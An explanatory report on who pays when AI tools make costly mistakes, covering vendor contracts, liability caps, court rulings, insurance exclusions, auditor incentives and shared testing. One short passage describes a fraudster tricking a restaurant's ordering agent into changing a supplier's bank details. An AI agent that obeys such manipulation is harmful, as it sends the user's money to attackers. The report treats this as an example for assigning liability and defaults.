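The buyer's contract with the vendor, the courts and the buyer's insurance determine who pays when an AI tool makes a costly mistake. The big vendors' standard contracts leave almost all of the loss with the buyer, and more insurers are now refusing to cover it. If the buyer has few assets, the people it harmed can end up bearing much of the loss.

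### What the big vendors promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all leave customers to check the output. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer must decide whether a person should review the output before anyone uses it, and must warn its own users that factual claims "should not be relied upon without independently checking their accuracy". The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for judging accuracy.

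This duty covers AI agents' actions as well as their words. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) hold customers responsible for what their agents do, including any purchases, and require them to set limits and review the agents' actions. Google's terms for the Business Edition of Gemini Enterprise make the buyer solely responsible for configuring and supervising agents.

The vendors promise to pay for some lawsuits against their customers, a promise known as an indemnity, but they cap what a customer can recover for other losses.

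| Agreement | Lawsuits the vendor will pay for | Usual cap on other damages |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commercial terms | Intellectual property claims over paid use and its output | Fees for the past 12 months |
| OpenAI, business agreement | Intellectual property claims over the service, and for some customers over its output | Payments in the past 12 months |
| Google, Gemini Enterprise Business Edition | Unclear for this edition | $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater |

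OpenAI kept its cap in its current agreement, dated January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. Google's cap comes from its general terms of service, also quoted in ConductAtlas. Google lists Gemini Enterprise among the cloud services with an AI indemnity, but the Business Edition isn't governed by the cloud terms, so a small firm would have to ask whether the indemnity applies.

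The vendors' indemnities may cover a hospital if an artist sues because an AI image copied her work, but none of them helps if a patient sues because an AI scribe wrote down the wrong dose. Anthropic does not warrant that its output is accurate. OpenAI warrants only that its service will match its documentation, and specifically declines to guarantee accuracy.

Suppose the eight-person restaurant pays $1,920 a year for its AI plan, and a mistake by the tool costs it $50,000. Even if the restaurant proved the vendor was at fault, it could normally recover no more than $1,920, or less than 4 per cent of the loss. Anthropic and OpenAI also exclude lost profits, which may be most of what the restaurant lost. OpenAI and Google lift their liability caps for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, but both are hard to prove.

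The buyer's own promises can be more expensive. OpenAI's customers must cover its costs if a third party sues it over their applications or content, and the 12-month liability cap doesn't limit this obligation. Anthropic asks for a narrower indemnity that covers its customers' inputs and forbidden uses, but it is also uncapped.

Small firms also get less protection from their contracts. OpenAI extends its indemnity for output to customers who build software on its models and those on its Enterprise, education and health care plans, but it doesn't name ChatGPT Business, the plan an eight-person firm would normally buy. Anthropic's customers give up the right to join a class action. If a fault cost a thousand firms $1,500 each, every firm would have to start its own arbitration, which would probably cost more than the firm could win.

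These terms are typical. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents from nine providers of AI coding tools and found that they consistently gave users both the rights to the output and responsibility for its correctness. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and Birhane, 2026) examined six generative AI services from the viewpoint of a European consumer and found that all six disclaimed any assurance of quality, whether the service was free or paid.

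Ordinary software vendors also cap their liability. AI vendors' contracts differ more in their warranties, according to Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, which uses data from the contract-rating company TermScout.

| Clause | AI vendors | Software vendors generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
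| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Mack doesn't give the number of AI contracts. The data date from early 2025 and may be out of date on indemnities. Only a third of the AI vendors covered intellectual property claims then, but Anthropic and OpenAI both do now.

### Why small buyers accept the standard terms

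A small buyer has little to gain from negotiating. Suppose a lawyer charges $400 an hour and needs ten hours to persuade the restaurant's vendor to raise its cap from $1,920 to $50,000. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a $50,000 loss that the vendor is liable for, the higher cap is worth about $480 a year. The restaurant would need more than eight years to recover the $4,000 fee.

A consultancy of the same size with a 20 per cent margin would reach the same answer, so the problem is size. A national grocer that spends $5 million a year on AI can afford the lawyer, and the vendor has a reason to accommodate it. A thin margin could still affect what the grocer asks for, because negotiators under pressure to cut costs may use their bargaining power to get a lower price instead of a better warranty.

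Even very large buyers don't seem to shift the duty to check output onto the AI company. Anthropic agreed that, for sales to the US government through the reseller Carahsoft, its policies would stay as they were when an order began, while business customers on the standard terms can face changes at 30 days' notice. But the government still has to evaluate the output, as do government buyers under their agreement with OpenAI.

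Many small buyers may not know they have accepted these obligations. Treude found that vendors rarely mention them in the product, so users may see them only once, in a long legal document, when they create an account.

### Who can prevent an error most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent it, which lowers the combined cost of accidents and precautions. The party that can prevent an error most cheaply depends on the kind of error.

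The first case is a *flaw in the model*, such as an update that causes an AI scribe to drop the word "not" from some sentences, so that "not allergic to penicillin" becomes "allergic to penicillin". The vendor could find the flaw with a $200,000 test. If 1,000 hospitals each ran a $50,000 test instead, they would spend $50 million to find the same flaw. The vendor should pay for the harm, unless the hospital knew about the flaw and did nothing.

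Liability for a *bad configuration* is harder to assign. Suppose a fraudster tricks the restaurant's ordering agent into changing a supplier's bank details, which it has permission to do. The owner could have removed that permission in a few minutes, and she knows better than the vendor what her agent needs to do. But the vendor could have switched it off by default at almost no cost. It makes sense for the vendor to pay if it shipped the agent with a dangerous default, and for the owner to if she loosened a safe one after a clear warning.

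The buyer can usually remedy an *unread output* most cheaply, by reading it. If a draft note contains ten times the normal dose, a doctor can spot it in seconds, and the vendor may have no way of knowing which dose the doctor intended. But reading the draft doesn't help much if the scribe has left out a symptom that the patient mentioned 20 minutes earlier, because the doctor would have to remember it or listen to the recording again. In that case, better testing by the vendor is probably cheaper, even though the doctor signed the note.

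The vendors' standard terms treat these errors alike. Treude points out that the terms also treat an agent's actions as the user's own, however little the user supervised it. This makes sense when a programmer accepts suggested code one line at a time, but less so when an agent changes fifty files overnight.

If negotiation cost nothing, buyers could pay vendors to accept liability for the errors that vendors can prevent more cheaply than buyers can. But small buyers don't negotiate, and a patient whose notes list the wrong dose is not a party to the contract.

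### What courts have decided so far

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to a grandmother's funeral, that customers could buy a ticket at once and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website ruled out applications after the journey. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

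The tribunal rejected this argument. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The airline had to pay C$812, including interest and fees. The result fits Calabresi's principle, because the airline could correct the chatbot once for all its customers. The decision doesn't bind other courts, though, and the tribunal didn't consider whether the airline could recover the money from a software supplier.

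Vendors have had mixed results when third parties sue them directly. *Walters v. OpenAI* arose after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. That September, a German court provisionally barred Elon Musk's company xAI from repeating a false statement by its chatbot Grok about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. Both cases concerned damage to reputation, so they are only a rough guide to how courts would treat a wrong dose or a mistaken payment.

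*Mobley v. Workday* matters more to companies that sell AI to businesses. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software screened him out of more than 100 jobs because of his age, race and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants across the country. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated, but they show that a vendor can face a large lawsuit from people who never agreed to its terms.

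A liability cap in the vendor's contract with an employer doesn't limit what a job applicant can claim from the vendor. If the employer has agreed to indemnify the vendor, the vendor may be able to recover the cost from the employer. But an indemnity from a firm with no money is worth little, so the vendor would bear the cost itself.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A company that makes a defective product can't use a contract to avoid liability to anyone the product injures. The directive covers injuries and damage to private property, so it could help a patient harmed by a faulty AI tool but not a restaurant that lost profits because of one.

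### What happens when one side carries all the liability

Placing all the liability on buyers works badly if they can't pay. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same AI agent and, as in the earlier refund example, each has a 1 per cent chance a year of a failure that costs its customers $1 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year, which the vendor could prevent by spending $3 million.

If each firm has only $200,000 in assets, it expects to lose $2,000 a year. Together, the firms would therefore pay at most $2 million for a safer agent, which is less than the cost of making the agent safer. So the vendor leaves the agent as it is, and the firms' customers bear an expected $8 million of harm a year. This happens even if every firm understands the risk perfectly.

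If the vendor is liable instead, it spends the $3 million and raises its price by $3,000 per firm. A firm with $1 million in assets saves an expected $10,000, so it is $7,000 better off. A firm with $200,000 saves only $2,000, so it is $1,000 worse off and might stop using the agent if its margin is very thin. That could be a net gain even if the firm loses by it, because the firm's customers had been subsidising the agent by bearing most of the risk.

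Buyers may stop being careful if the vendor is liable for errors. In the earlier billing example, a $40,000 review prevents $48,000 of the $60,000 of harm that the tool's errors would do. If the vendor pays for all the harm, the buyer saves nothing by reviewing the answers and has little reason to continue. Without the review, the vendor has to add the full $60,000 to its price. With it, the buyer would have spent $40,000 and the vendor would have needed to add only $12,000. The buyer therefore pays $8,000 more in total, and the errors do $48,000 more harm. Careful buyers also subsidise careless ones if the vendor charges them all the same price.

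A contract can make the vendor liable only if the buyer has done certain checks. OpenAI already sets a similar condition on its intellectual property indemnity for output, which lapses if the customer disabled or ignored a relevant safety feature. A vendor could likewise promise to cover an agent's mistaken payments as long as the buyer kept the approval step switched on. The buyer would need an audit log to prove the step was on, and many cheaper plans don't include one.

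Catalini and colleagues expect vendors to start selling this kind of promise, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". They think a company's value will come to depend on its ability to insure and stand behind what its AI does. Under the standard terms of late 2026, vendors promise far less than this.

### What ordinary business insurance leaves out

Businesses have usually relied on insurance policies that don't mention AI. General liability insurance covers injuries, property damage and some harms from advertising, such as defamation. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, pays when bad work costs a client money. Cyber insurance mainly covers hacking and data loss.

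In January 2026, Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy wording for US insurers, released forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. According to Carrier Management (2026), insurers have increasingly asked state regulators for permission to use three of the forms. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes injuries, property damage and advertising harms arising out of generative AI.

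*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big I, a US association of insurance agents, reproduces the exclusions' broad definition of generative AI as any machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. An AI scribe and a customer service chatbot clearly qualify. Insurers and customers might disagree about a sepsis alarm that produces only a risk score. They might also disagree about whether the exclusion applies when a builder uses ChatGPT to draft a work plan and then injures someone, because American courts often read the phrase "arising out of" broadly. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects such exclusions to lead to disputes over cover.

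For many everyday AI errors, though, the general liability exclusion changes little. If a chatbot quotes the wrong refund, nobody is injured and no property is damaged, so a general liability policy probably wouldn't have paid anyway. Professional liability policies matter more for mistakes like this, and *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are becoming more common in those too.

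Nobody seems to know how many buyers have lost cover. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, but that count doesn't show what share of policies have one. Insurers can choose whether to use the ISO forms, and most still have no AI wording, according to a think-tank report described in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). A policy that doesn't mention AI may pay for an AI error, but the buyer might find out whether it does only after a dispute.

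*AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reports that insurance brokers are urging businesses to check their policies. Erin Kenneally, a cyber insurance specialist, believes that many companies have lost cover for AI without knowing it and that most haven't bought a separate AI policy (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). She has a commercial interest in the matter, since her new company wants to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risks.

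An insurance exclusion for AI errors could make some buyers verify more, if they know about it. A firm with $2 million in assets would bear more of the loss from its own AI errors, so checking would be worth more to it. A firm with almost no assets has little more to lose than before, and the exclusion mainly hurts the customers the insurer would have paid.

### New policies that cover AI errors

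Some insurers sell cover for AI mistakes. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has offered aiSure since 2018. Munich Re assesses how well a model performs and then backs a guarantee of that performance, often one that a vendor gives its customers. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI tool performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 to 85 per cent, for example, the policy could cover the resulting losses. It wouldn't necessarily pay for a single mistake by a chatbot that was working as well as expected.

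Before an insurer can price these policies, it has to verify how often the tool fails, and the cost of that assessment is largely fixed. Suppose the restaurant wants cover for AI errors that cost it an average of $500 a year. If the insurer needs 35 per cent of the premium for its expenses and profit, it will charge about $770. If it also has to spend $5,000 assessing the restaurant's tool, the premium rises to at least $5,770, more than a quarter of the restaurant's $22,400 profit. A chain of 1,000 restaurants with the same margin could spread the cost of the assessment across its branches, at $5 each.

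Those figures are only illustrative, because insurers usually quote for each customer and publish few prices for AI cover. Small buyers also have less choice of insurer. Rosanes notes that no "admitted" product replaces the cover that the new exclusions remove. An admitted policy comes from an insurer licensed in the buyer's state, and a state fund normally pays at least part of the claims if that insurer fails. Buyers can buy from specialist insurers outside this system, such as those at Lloyd's, but then lose the state fund's protection.

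An insurer could save money by sending small buyers a questionnaire instead of testing their tools. It might ask whether a person reviews important output, whether agents have spending limits and who can change the settings. These questions encourage inexpensive precautions, but a busy owner can tick "yes" and change nothing. The insurer may then refuse a claim because the answer was false, and the owner will have paid the premium without getting the tool checked or the loss covered.

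Cyber insurance has already been through a similar cycle. The law firm Fenwick describes how insurers first covered hacking under policies that didn't mention it, then excluded it and sold separate cover. For years many insurers asked little about a customer's security. After ransomware losses surged around 2020, they raised prices and began to require precautions such as a second login step. Insurance helped to spread this precaution, which was cheap and worked in almost any business.

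AI has fewer precautions of that kind. Kenneally says that standard cybersecurity controls made no difference in 92 per cent of AI incidents. A spending limit would suit most agents, but a useful test of an AI scribe depends on the clinic's patients, and a useful test of a legal tool depends on the firm's cases. It is therefore much easier for insurers to make small buyers choose safer settings than to make them run local evaluations.

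For now, insurance is more likely to leave small buyers without cover than to make them verify more. The main obstacle is their size, because insurers struggle to recover their fixed costs from a small premium. A thin margin makes any premium harder to afford, and an owner with few assets has little reason to pay for cover that mostly protects other people. Governments could require insurance, as many do for cars, but a small firm that couldn't get a policy at a reasonable price might then give up a useful tool.

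Insurance would usually cost less if the vendor bought it and included it in the price of its product. An insurer could then assess an AI scribe once for all the clinics that use it. Each clinic would still have to check its own settings and read its own drafts, and the policy could exclude clinics that didn't.

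## Audits and shared testing: who pays the checker

An outside auditor can examine an AI tool once on behalf of many buyers, which would help those that can't afford their own tests. But an auditor that depends on a vendor for its income has a reason to overlook the vendor's faults. Studies of pollution audits, car inspections and factory inspections suggest that auditors report fewer problems when the company they examine pays them.

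### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. An auditor who filed a false report could lose certification.

This threat didn't work well. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors apparently kept their prices low by skipping some measurements.

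The researchers and the regulator tested a different system for two years at 473 small and medium-sized plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the result.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning the plant.
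- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

At plants under the old system, auditors reported that about 85 per cent of readings met the legal limit, while the engineers found that 56 per cent did. Under the new system the figures were about 67 and 62 per cent, so the gap shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

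Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, if a central pool pays a fixed fee but plants still choose their auditors, an auditor can attract business by being lenient. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but all the auditors in the new system received it at the same time.

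According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat's regulator began requiring random assignment of auditors in 2015. The better audits cost nearly twice the usual price. Funds raised for the study covered the extra cost during the experiment, so a permanent version for AI would need another payer. Vendors could each pay a set fee to an independent body, which would choose the auditor and pay for some repeat tests. If a test costs $200,000 and the body repeats one in five, the average cost is $240,000 per tool.

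### Inspectors who compete for customers

Competition normally encourages companies to please their customers, but an inspector's customer may just want to pass. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private facilities in New York State in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Most of these facilities also repair cars, so passing a polluting car can win them the owner's repair work for years.

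On average, 93 per cent of cars passed. Each additional facility within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate about 0.07 percentage points higher, or about 70 fewer failures per 100,000 cars. That difference is small, but pass rates kept rising until a facility had about five or six nearby competitors.

The study was observational, so facilities in busy areas could differ in other ways. However, nearby competitors made no clear difference at facilities that tested only their own organisation's fleet and so had no customers to lose. Competitors also had little effect on the results for newer cars, whose tests were harder to manipulate. Both findings suggest that competition for customers caused the leniency.

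The second finding is encouraging for AI audits. An auditor has less room to please a vendor if it must use standard cases the vendor hasn't seen and publish the score. An auditor that writes its own test and reports only "pass" can be lenient without anyone noticing.

Factory inspections show a smaller effect. Multinational companies hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers, and sometimes make the supplier pay. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill found that auditors recorded an average of 5.9 violations when the supplier or its agent paid and 6.5 when the multinational did. The study compared audits of the same supplier, and interviews suggested that a supplier's record didn't influence who paid. But nobody repeated the inspections, so the study can't show which count was more accurate.

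Who did the audit mattered, as well as who paid for it. Auditors found 4 per cent fewer violations when someone on the team had inspected the supplier before, and slightly more violations when they had taken more training courses. An AI buyer that pays for its own audit could therefore still get a poor one if it hires an inexperienced auditor or uses the same auditor every year.

### What audits and certificates cost

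The cheapest AI audits cover one narrow question. New York City requires employers to have hiring tools checked for bias every year. In *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?*, Langley (2026) says his own firm charges $1,950 for one tool. He says that large firms often charge tens of thousands of dollars for complicated cases and that most auditors don't publish their prices.

A broader option is certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Schellman, which issues these certificates, says the standard is for organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it. Elevate Consult reports that Schellman charges $20,000 to $40,000 for the first year's audits. Preparing for them costs extra, and CertPro's *ISO 42001 Certification Cost* puts the full initial cost at $15,000 to $60,000 for most small and medium-sized organisations.

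The table compares these prices with the yearly operating profits of three buyers from earlier examples: the eight-person restaurant ($22,400), the consultancy with the same sales and a 20 per cent margin ($160,000), and the 40-bed hospital ($600,000).

| Service | Price | Share of restaurant's profit | Share of consultancy's profit | Share of hospital's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit of one hiring tool | $1,950 | 9% | 1% | 0.3% |
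| ISO 42001, auditor's fees in the first year | $20,000–$40,000 | 89–179% | 13–25% | 3–7% |
| ISO 42001, full initial cost | $15,000–$60,000 | 67–268% | 9–38% | 3–10% |

The restaurant and the consultancy are the same size, so the difference between them comes entirely from their margins. Few restaurants would want an ISO certificate, but a care home or a small clinic with a similar profit might need one to win a contract.

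Certification could cost the hospital much more than the table shows. Elevate Consult's *Is Managed ISO 42001 Compliance Support Worth Your Budget?* gives a total of $180,000 to $320,000 for organisations with 200 to 500 employees. If the hospital has 250 employees, that would be 30 to 53 per cent of its yearly profit. Later audits add $8,000 to $15,000 a year for most organisations. Elevate Consult and CertPro both sell help with certification, and they disagree about what the certifier BSI charges, so their estimates are only a rough guide.

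An ISO 42001 auditor examines an organisation's policies, risk assessments and other documents, so a hospital could pay for certification and still not know how often its AI scribe leaves out a symptom. For the same money, it might learn more by testing the scribe on recordings of the hospital's own patient visits.

### The saving from testing once

Suppose 500 hospitals use the same scribe. If each spends $50,000 on a full evaluation, they spend $25 million in total, much of it repeating the same work. If a central laboratory instead tests the scribe thoroughly for $200,000 and each hospital spends $10,000 on a shorter local check, the total is $5.2 million, or 79 per cent less.

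More generally, if N buyers each spend T on a full test, the total is NT. If a central test costs C and each local check costs L, the total is C + NL. Sharing is cheaper when:

N > C/(T − L)

With these figures, C/(T − L) is 200,000/40,000, or 5, so sharing saves money for any group of more than five hospitals, which could include a small regional group.

The central test costs $400 per hospital and the local checks make up 96 per cent of the shared bill, so the best way to help buyers with thin margins is to make the local check cheaper. At $10,000, the local check is less than 2 per cent of the 40-bed hospital's yearly profit, but it would take 45 per cent of the restaurant's. The restaurant needs something simpler, such as a ready-made set of 50 customer questions that the owner can put to a chatbot in an afternoon.

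Shared testing also needs a way to collect payment, because hospitals can use public results without contributing. If only 50 of the 500 contributed, the central test would cost them $4,000 each. Charging the vendor avoids this problem, because the vendor can add the $400 to every customer's price.

### What a central test can miss

A central laboratory can test whether an AI scribe confuses similar drug names or drops the word "not", but it can't easily test how the scribe performs in one hospital's noisy emergency department, with its patients' accents and its own note templates. It also can't tell whether the hospital has given the right staff access, or whether doctors read the drafts before signing them. A good result elsewhere isn't enough, because sepsis alarms have already caused problems at hospitals other than those that developed them.

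Each update to the scribe can also make the central result outdated, so a certificate from two years ago may be weak evidence about the current version. If the vendor releases four major updates a year and the laboratory repeats the full test each time, testing costs $800,000 a year, or $1,600 per hospital. That is still much less than the cost of 500 separate evaluations.

Relying on one laboratory also means that if its test misses a serious fault, all 500 hospitals may trust a faulty scribe. Suppose the test has an 80 per cent chance of finding such a fault. If ten hospitals instead tested the scribe separately, each with only a 30 per cent chance of finding the fault, there would be a 97 per cent chance that at least one found it, assuming their results were independent. The other hospitals would benefit only if that hospital shared what it found.

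Some of the savings could pay for a second central test by a different team. On the same assumption, if each test had an 80 per cent chance of finding the fault, there would be a 96 per cent chance that at least one of them found it. The total bill would rise from $5.2 million to $5.4 million.

### Schemes that share the work

Hospital systems already pay for tests that their members share, but an independent hospital has to find partners that use the same tool.

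The largest effort to help all US hospitals shares advice more than test results. The Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI, whose 3,000 member organisations included rural health systems. In 2026 the Coalition published detailed guides to managing AI and the Joint Commission launched a certificate for responsible use, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Critical access hospitals can also apply for the certificate.

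The guides save each hospital from paying to write its own policies from scratch. But the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that the certificate covers how a hospital governs its AI, and that certification doesn't involve evaluating individual products. So 500 certified hospitals could each still have to test the same scribe.

Moonshot AI's tests of the companies that run its Kimi models are closer to the central laboratory in the example, and buyers don't have to pay for them. A scheme funded by buyers or taxpayers would avoid Moonshot's conflict of interest, but it would need a steady source of money.

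Without a shared scheme, companies can pay for the same check several times. EcoVadis' *The Limitations and Evolving Role of On-site Supplier Audits* describes suppliers that had to undergo, and often pay for, a separate audit for each customer. EcoVadis says the cost is a bigger problem for small and medium-sized companies with low margins. EcoVadis sells an alternative to these audits and its figures are from 2013, but AI vendors could face the same problem if every hospital sends them a different questionnaire. A vendor that answers 500 questionnaires will probably include the cost in its price.

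### New York City makes the employer responsible

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants or employees. Before using such a tool, they must make sure an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The vendor can arrange the audit, but Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, says the employer is still responsible for complying. The law does not exempt small employers, according to Digital Applied (2026).

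Few employers seem to have published an audit. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes a search of 391 employers' websites that found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used a tool it covers, and employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether theirs counts.

The city has done little to find out. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,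 NYC Promises Improvements*.

Weak enforcement can make ignoring the law cheaper than complying. Digital Applied puts the fine at $375 a day for each violation. Suppose an employer thinks the city would notice a missing audit only one time in 17. A $1,950 audit would then save it money only if the fine would otherwise run for more than about 88 days. Employers with thin margins have the same incentive as rich ones, though they may be more tempted to save the $1,950.

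Even full compliance would leave many faults undiscovered, because the required audit checks whether a tool selects people of different races and sexes at different rates, but not whether it selects good employees. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interviewer's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English. A tool that made this mistake equally often for every group could pass the bias audit.

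### Laws that send more of the bill to vendors

The European Union's AI Act divides the work between vendors and buyers. For "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the vendor has to test the system, document it and show that it meets the Act's requirements. The buyer has to follow the vendor's instructions, assign a competent person to supervise the system, and monitor its operation.

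Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a European Commission estimate that complying with the Act adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. A care home with revenue of €10 million and a 2 per cent margin earns €200,000 a year, so covering that cost alone for one system would take 12 to 20 per cent of its profit. If a vendor spread the higher figure over 500 customers, each would pay about €81. The care home would still have to supervise the system, and Mills notes that buyers can't pass all the risk of breaking the law to their vendors.

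The original Act already gave small firms some relief. Small vendors can submit simpler technical documents, and a small firm's maximum fine is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of its revenue, while larger firms face the higher of the two. These measures reduce paperwork and penalties, but they don't pay for a buyer's staff to supervise an AI system.

Further changes in 2026 gave everyone more time to comply. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into other regulated products from 2028. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval in June. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as simplifying compliance while keeping the law's main provisions, and ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* adds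 that they simplify the duties of smaller organisations.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much for high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". A delay helps a buyer that is short of cash this year. But a care home with a 2 per cent margin every year will have no more money to spare in 2027, and its residents will have gone without the Act's protections in the meantime.

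Illinois will require audits of the largest AI developers instead of their customers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). From 2028, independent auditors must examine these developers' safety practices every year (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). Six large companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have also agreed to hire outside auditors under a voluntary accord with the White House, Reuters reported in December 2026.

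These audits cost small buyers almost nothing directly, since the developers can spread the expense over millions of users. But small buyers also learn little from them. An auditor could find that a developer manages the risk of cyberattacks well without learning whether a scribe built on its model records doses correctly. And if developers choose and pay their own auditors, they will recreate the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. Random repeat tests by a second auditor would make it riskier for the first to write a lenient report.

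### Exempting small buyers

To protect small buyers, lawmakers can exempt them from some of these duties. Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, excused many buyers with fewer than 50 employees from running a risk management programme and assessing their tools' impact every year. This exemption conflicts with Digital Applied's claim that a ten-person company in Colorado faces the same obligations as one of the largest firms in the country. To qualify, a buyer had to use the tool as the vendor intended, avoid training it on the buyer's own data, and give consumers access to any impact assessment the vendor had supplied. The exemption therefore relied on the vendor's checks in place of the buyer's.

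The best argument for an exemption is that some audits cost more than the harm they prevent. Suppose an audit costs $10,000 and prevents an average of $1 of harm each time a buyer uses the tool. The audit is worthwhile for a hospital that uses the tool 50,000 times a year, but not for a clinic that uses it 4,000 times. Forcing the clinic to pay would waste $6,000 and might lead it to give up a tool that helps its patients.

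But small buyers can together do a lot of harm. If 500 such clinics use the same tool, they use it 2 million times a year, and errors that an audit could prevent do $2 million of harm. Exempting all of them and doing nothing else would leave their patients to bear that harm, and many could recover little from a clinic with few assets. A $200,000 central test that prevented half of the harm would save $800,000 overall.

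The number of employees is also a poor measure of how much harm a buyer can do. A recruitment agency with ten employees could use AI to reject 100,000 applicants a year, while a factory with 200 employees might use the same tool to fill 30 vacancies. A threshold based on the number of people affected would fit the risk better, though regulators would find that number harder to check than a headcount.

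An exemption based on size also misses many of the buyers with the least money to spare. A 50-employee limit would exempt the eight-person consultancy with a 20 per cent margin but not a nursing home with 80 employees and a 2 per cent margin. Lawmakers could exempt companies with low profits instead, but owners can move profits between companies, and the exemption would reward badly run firms. Patients at an unprofitable nursing home need accurate medical records as much as anyone else.

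A more targeted rule would exempt small buyers from expensive evaluations but keep the duties that cost little. A small clinic could use any AI scribe that had passed a recent central test, as long as it kept the safe default settings, had a doctor read each draft and reported serious errors to the central laboratory. Vendors would pay most of the fixed cost of testing and recover it through their prices. The clinic would still have to pay for the doctor's time, a cost that can't be spread across other buyers through central testing.

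## Whether automated checking makes the cost problem go away

A second AI model might check each output for a few cents, reducing the cost that a thin margin makes hardest to bear and that shared testing doesn't reduce. In the earlier billing example, an employee reviews 20,000 answers a year for $40,000 and catches 80 per cent of the 200 errors. Suppose an AI checker costs 2 cents an answer and catches only 60 per cent. It costs $400 a year and prevents $36,000 of harm, not counting the time needed to correct the errors. A company that paid for only 2 per cent of that harm, or $720, would still gain from it. Cheap checking could therefore help both buyers with little cash and buyers that bear little of the harm.

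### Citation checking by courts

Courts could check citations themselves, as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson propose in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* An automated tool would flag doubtful citations before or when someone files a document. Taxpayers would pay for the tool, and law clerks would spend less time searching for cases that don't exist.

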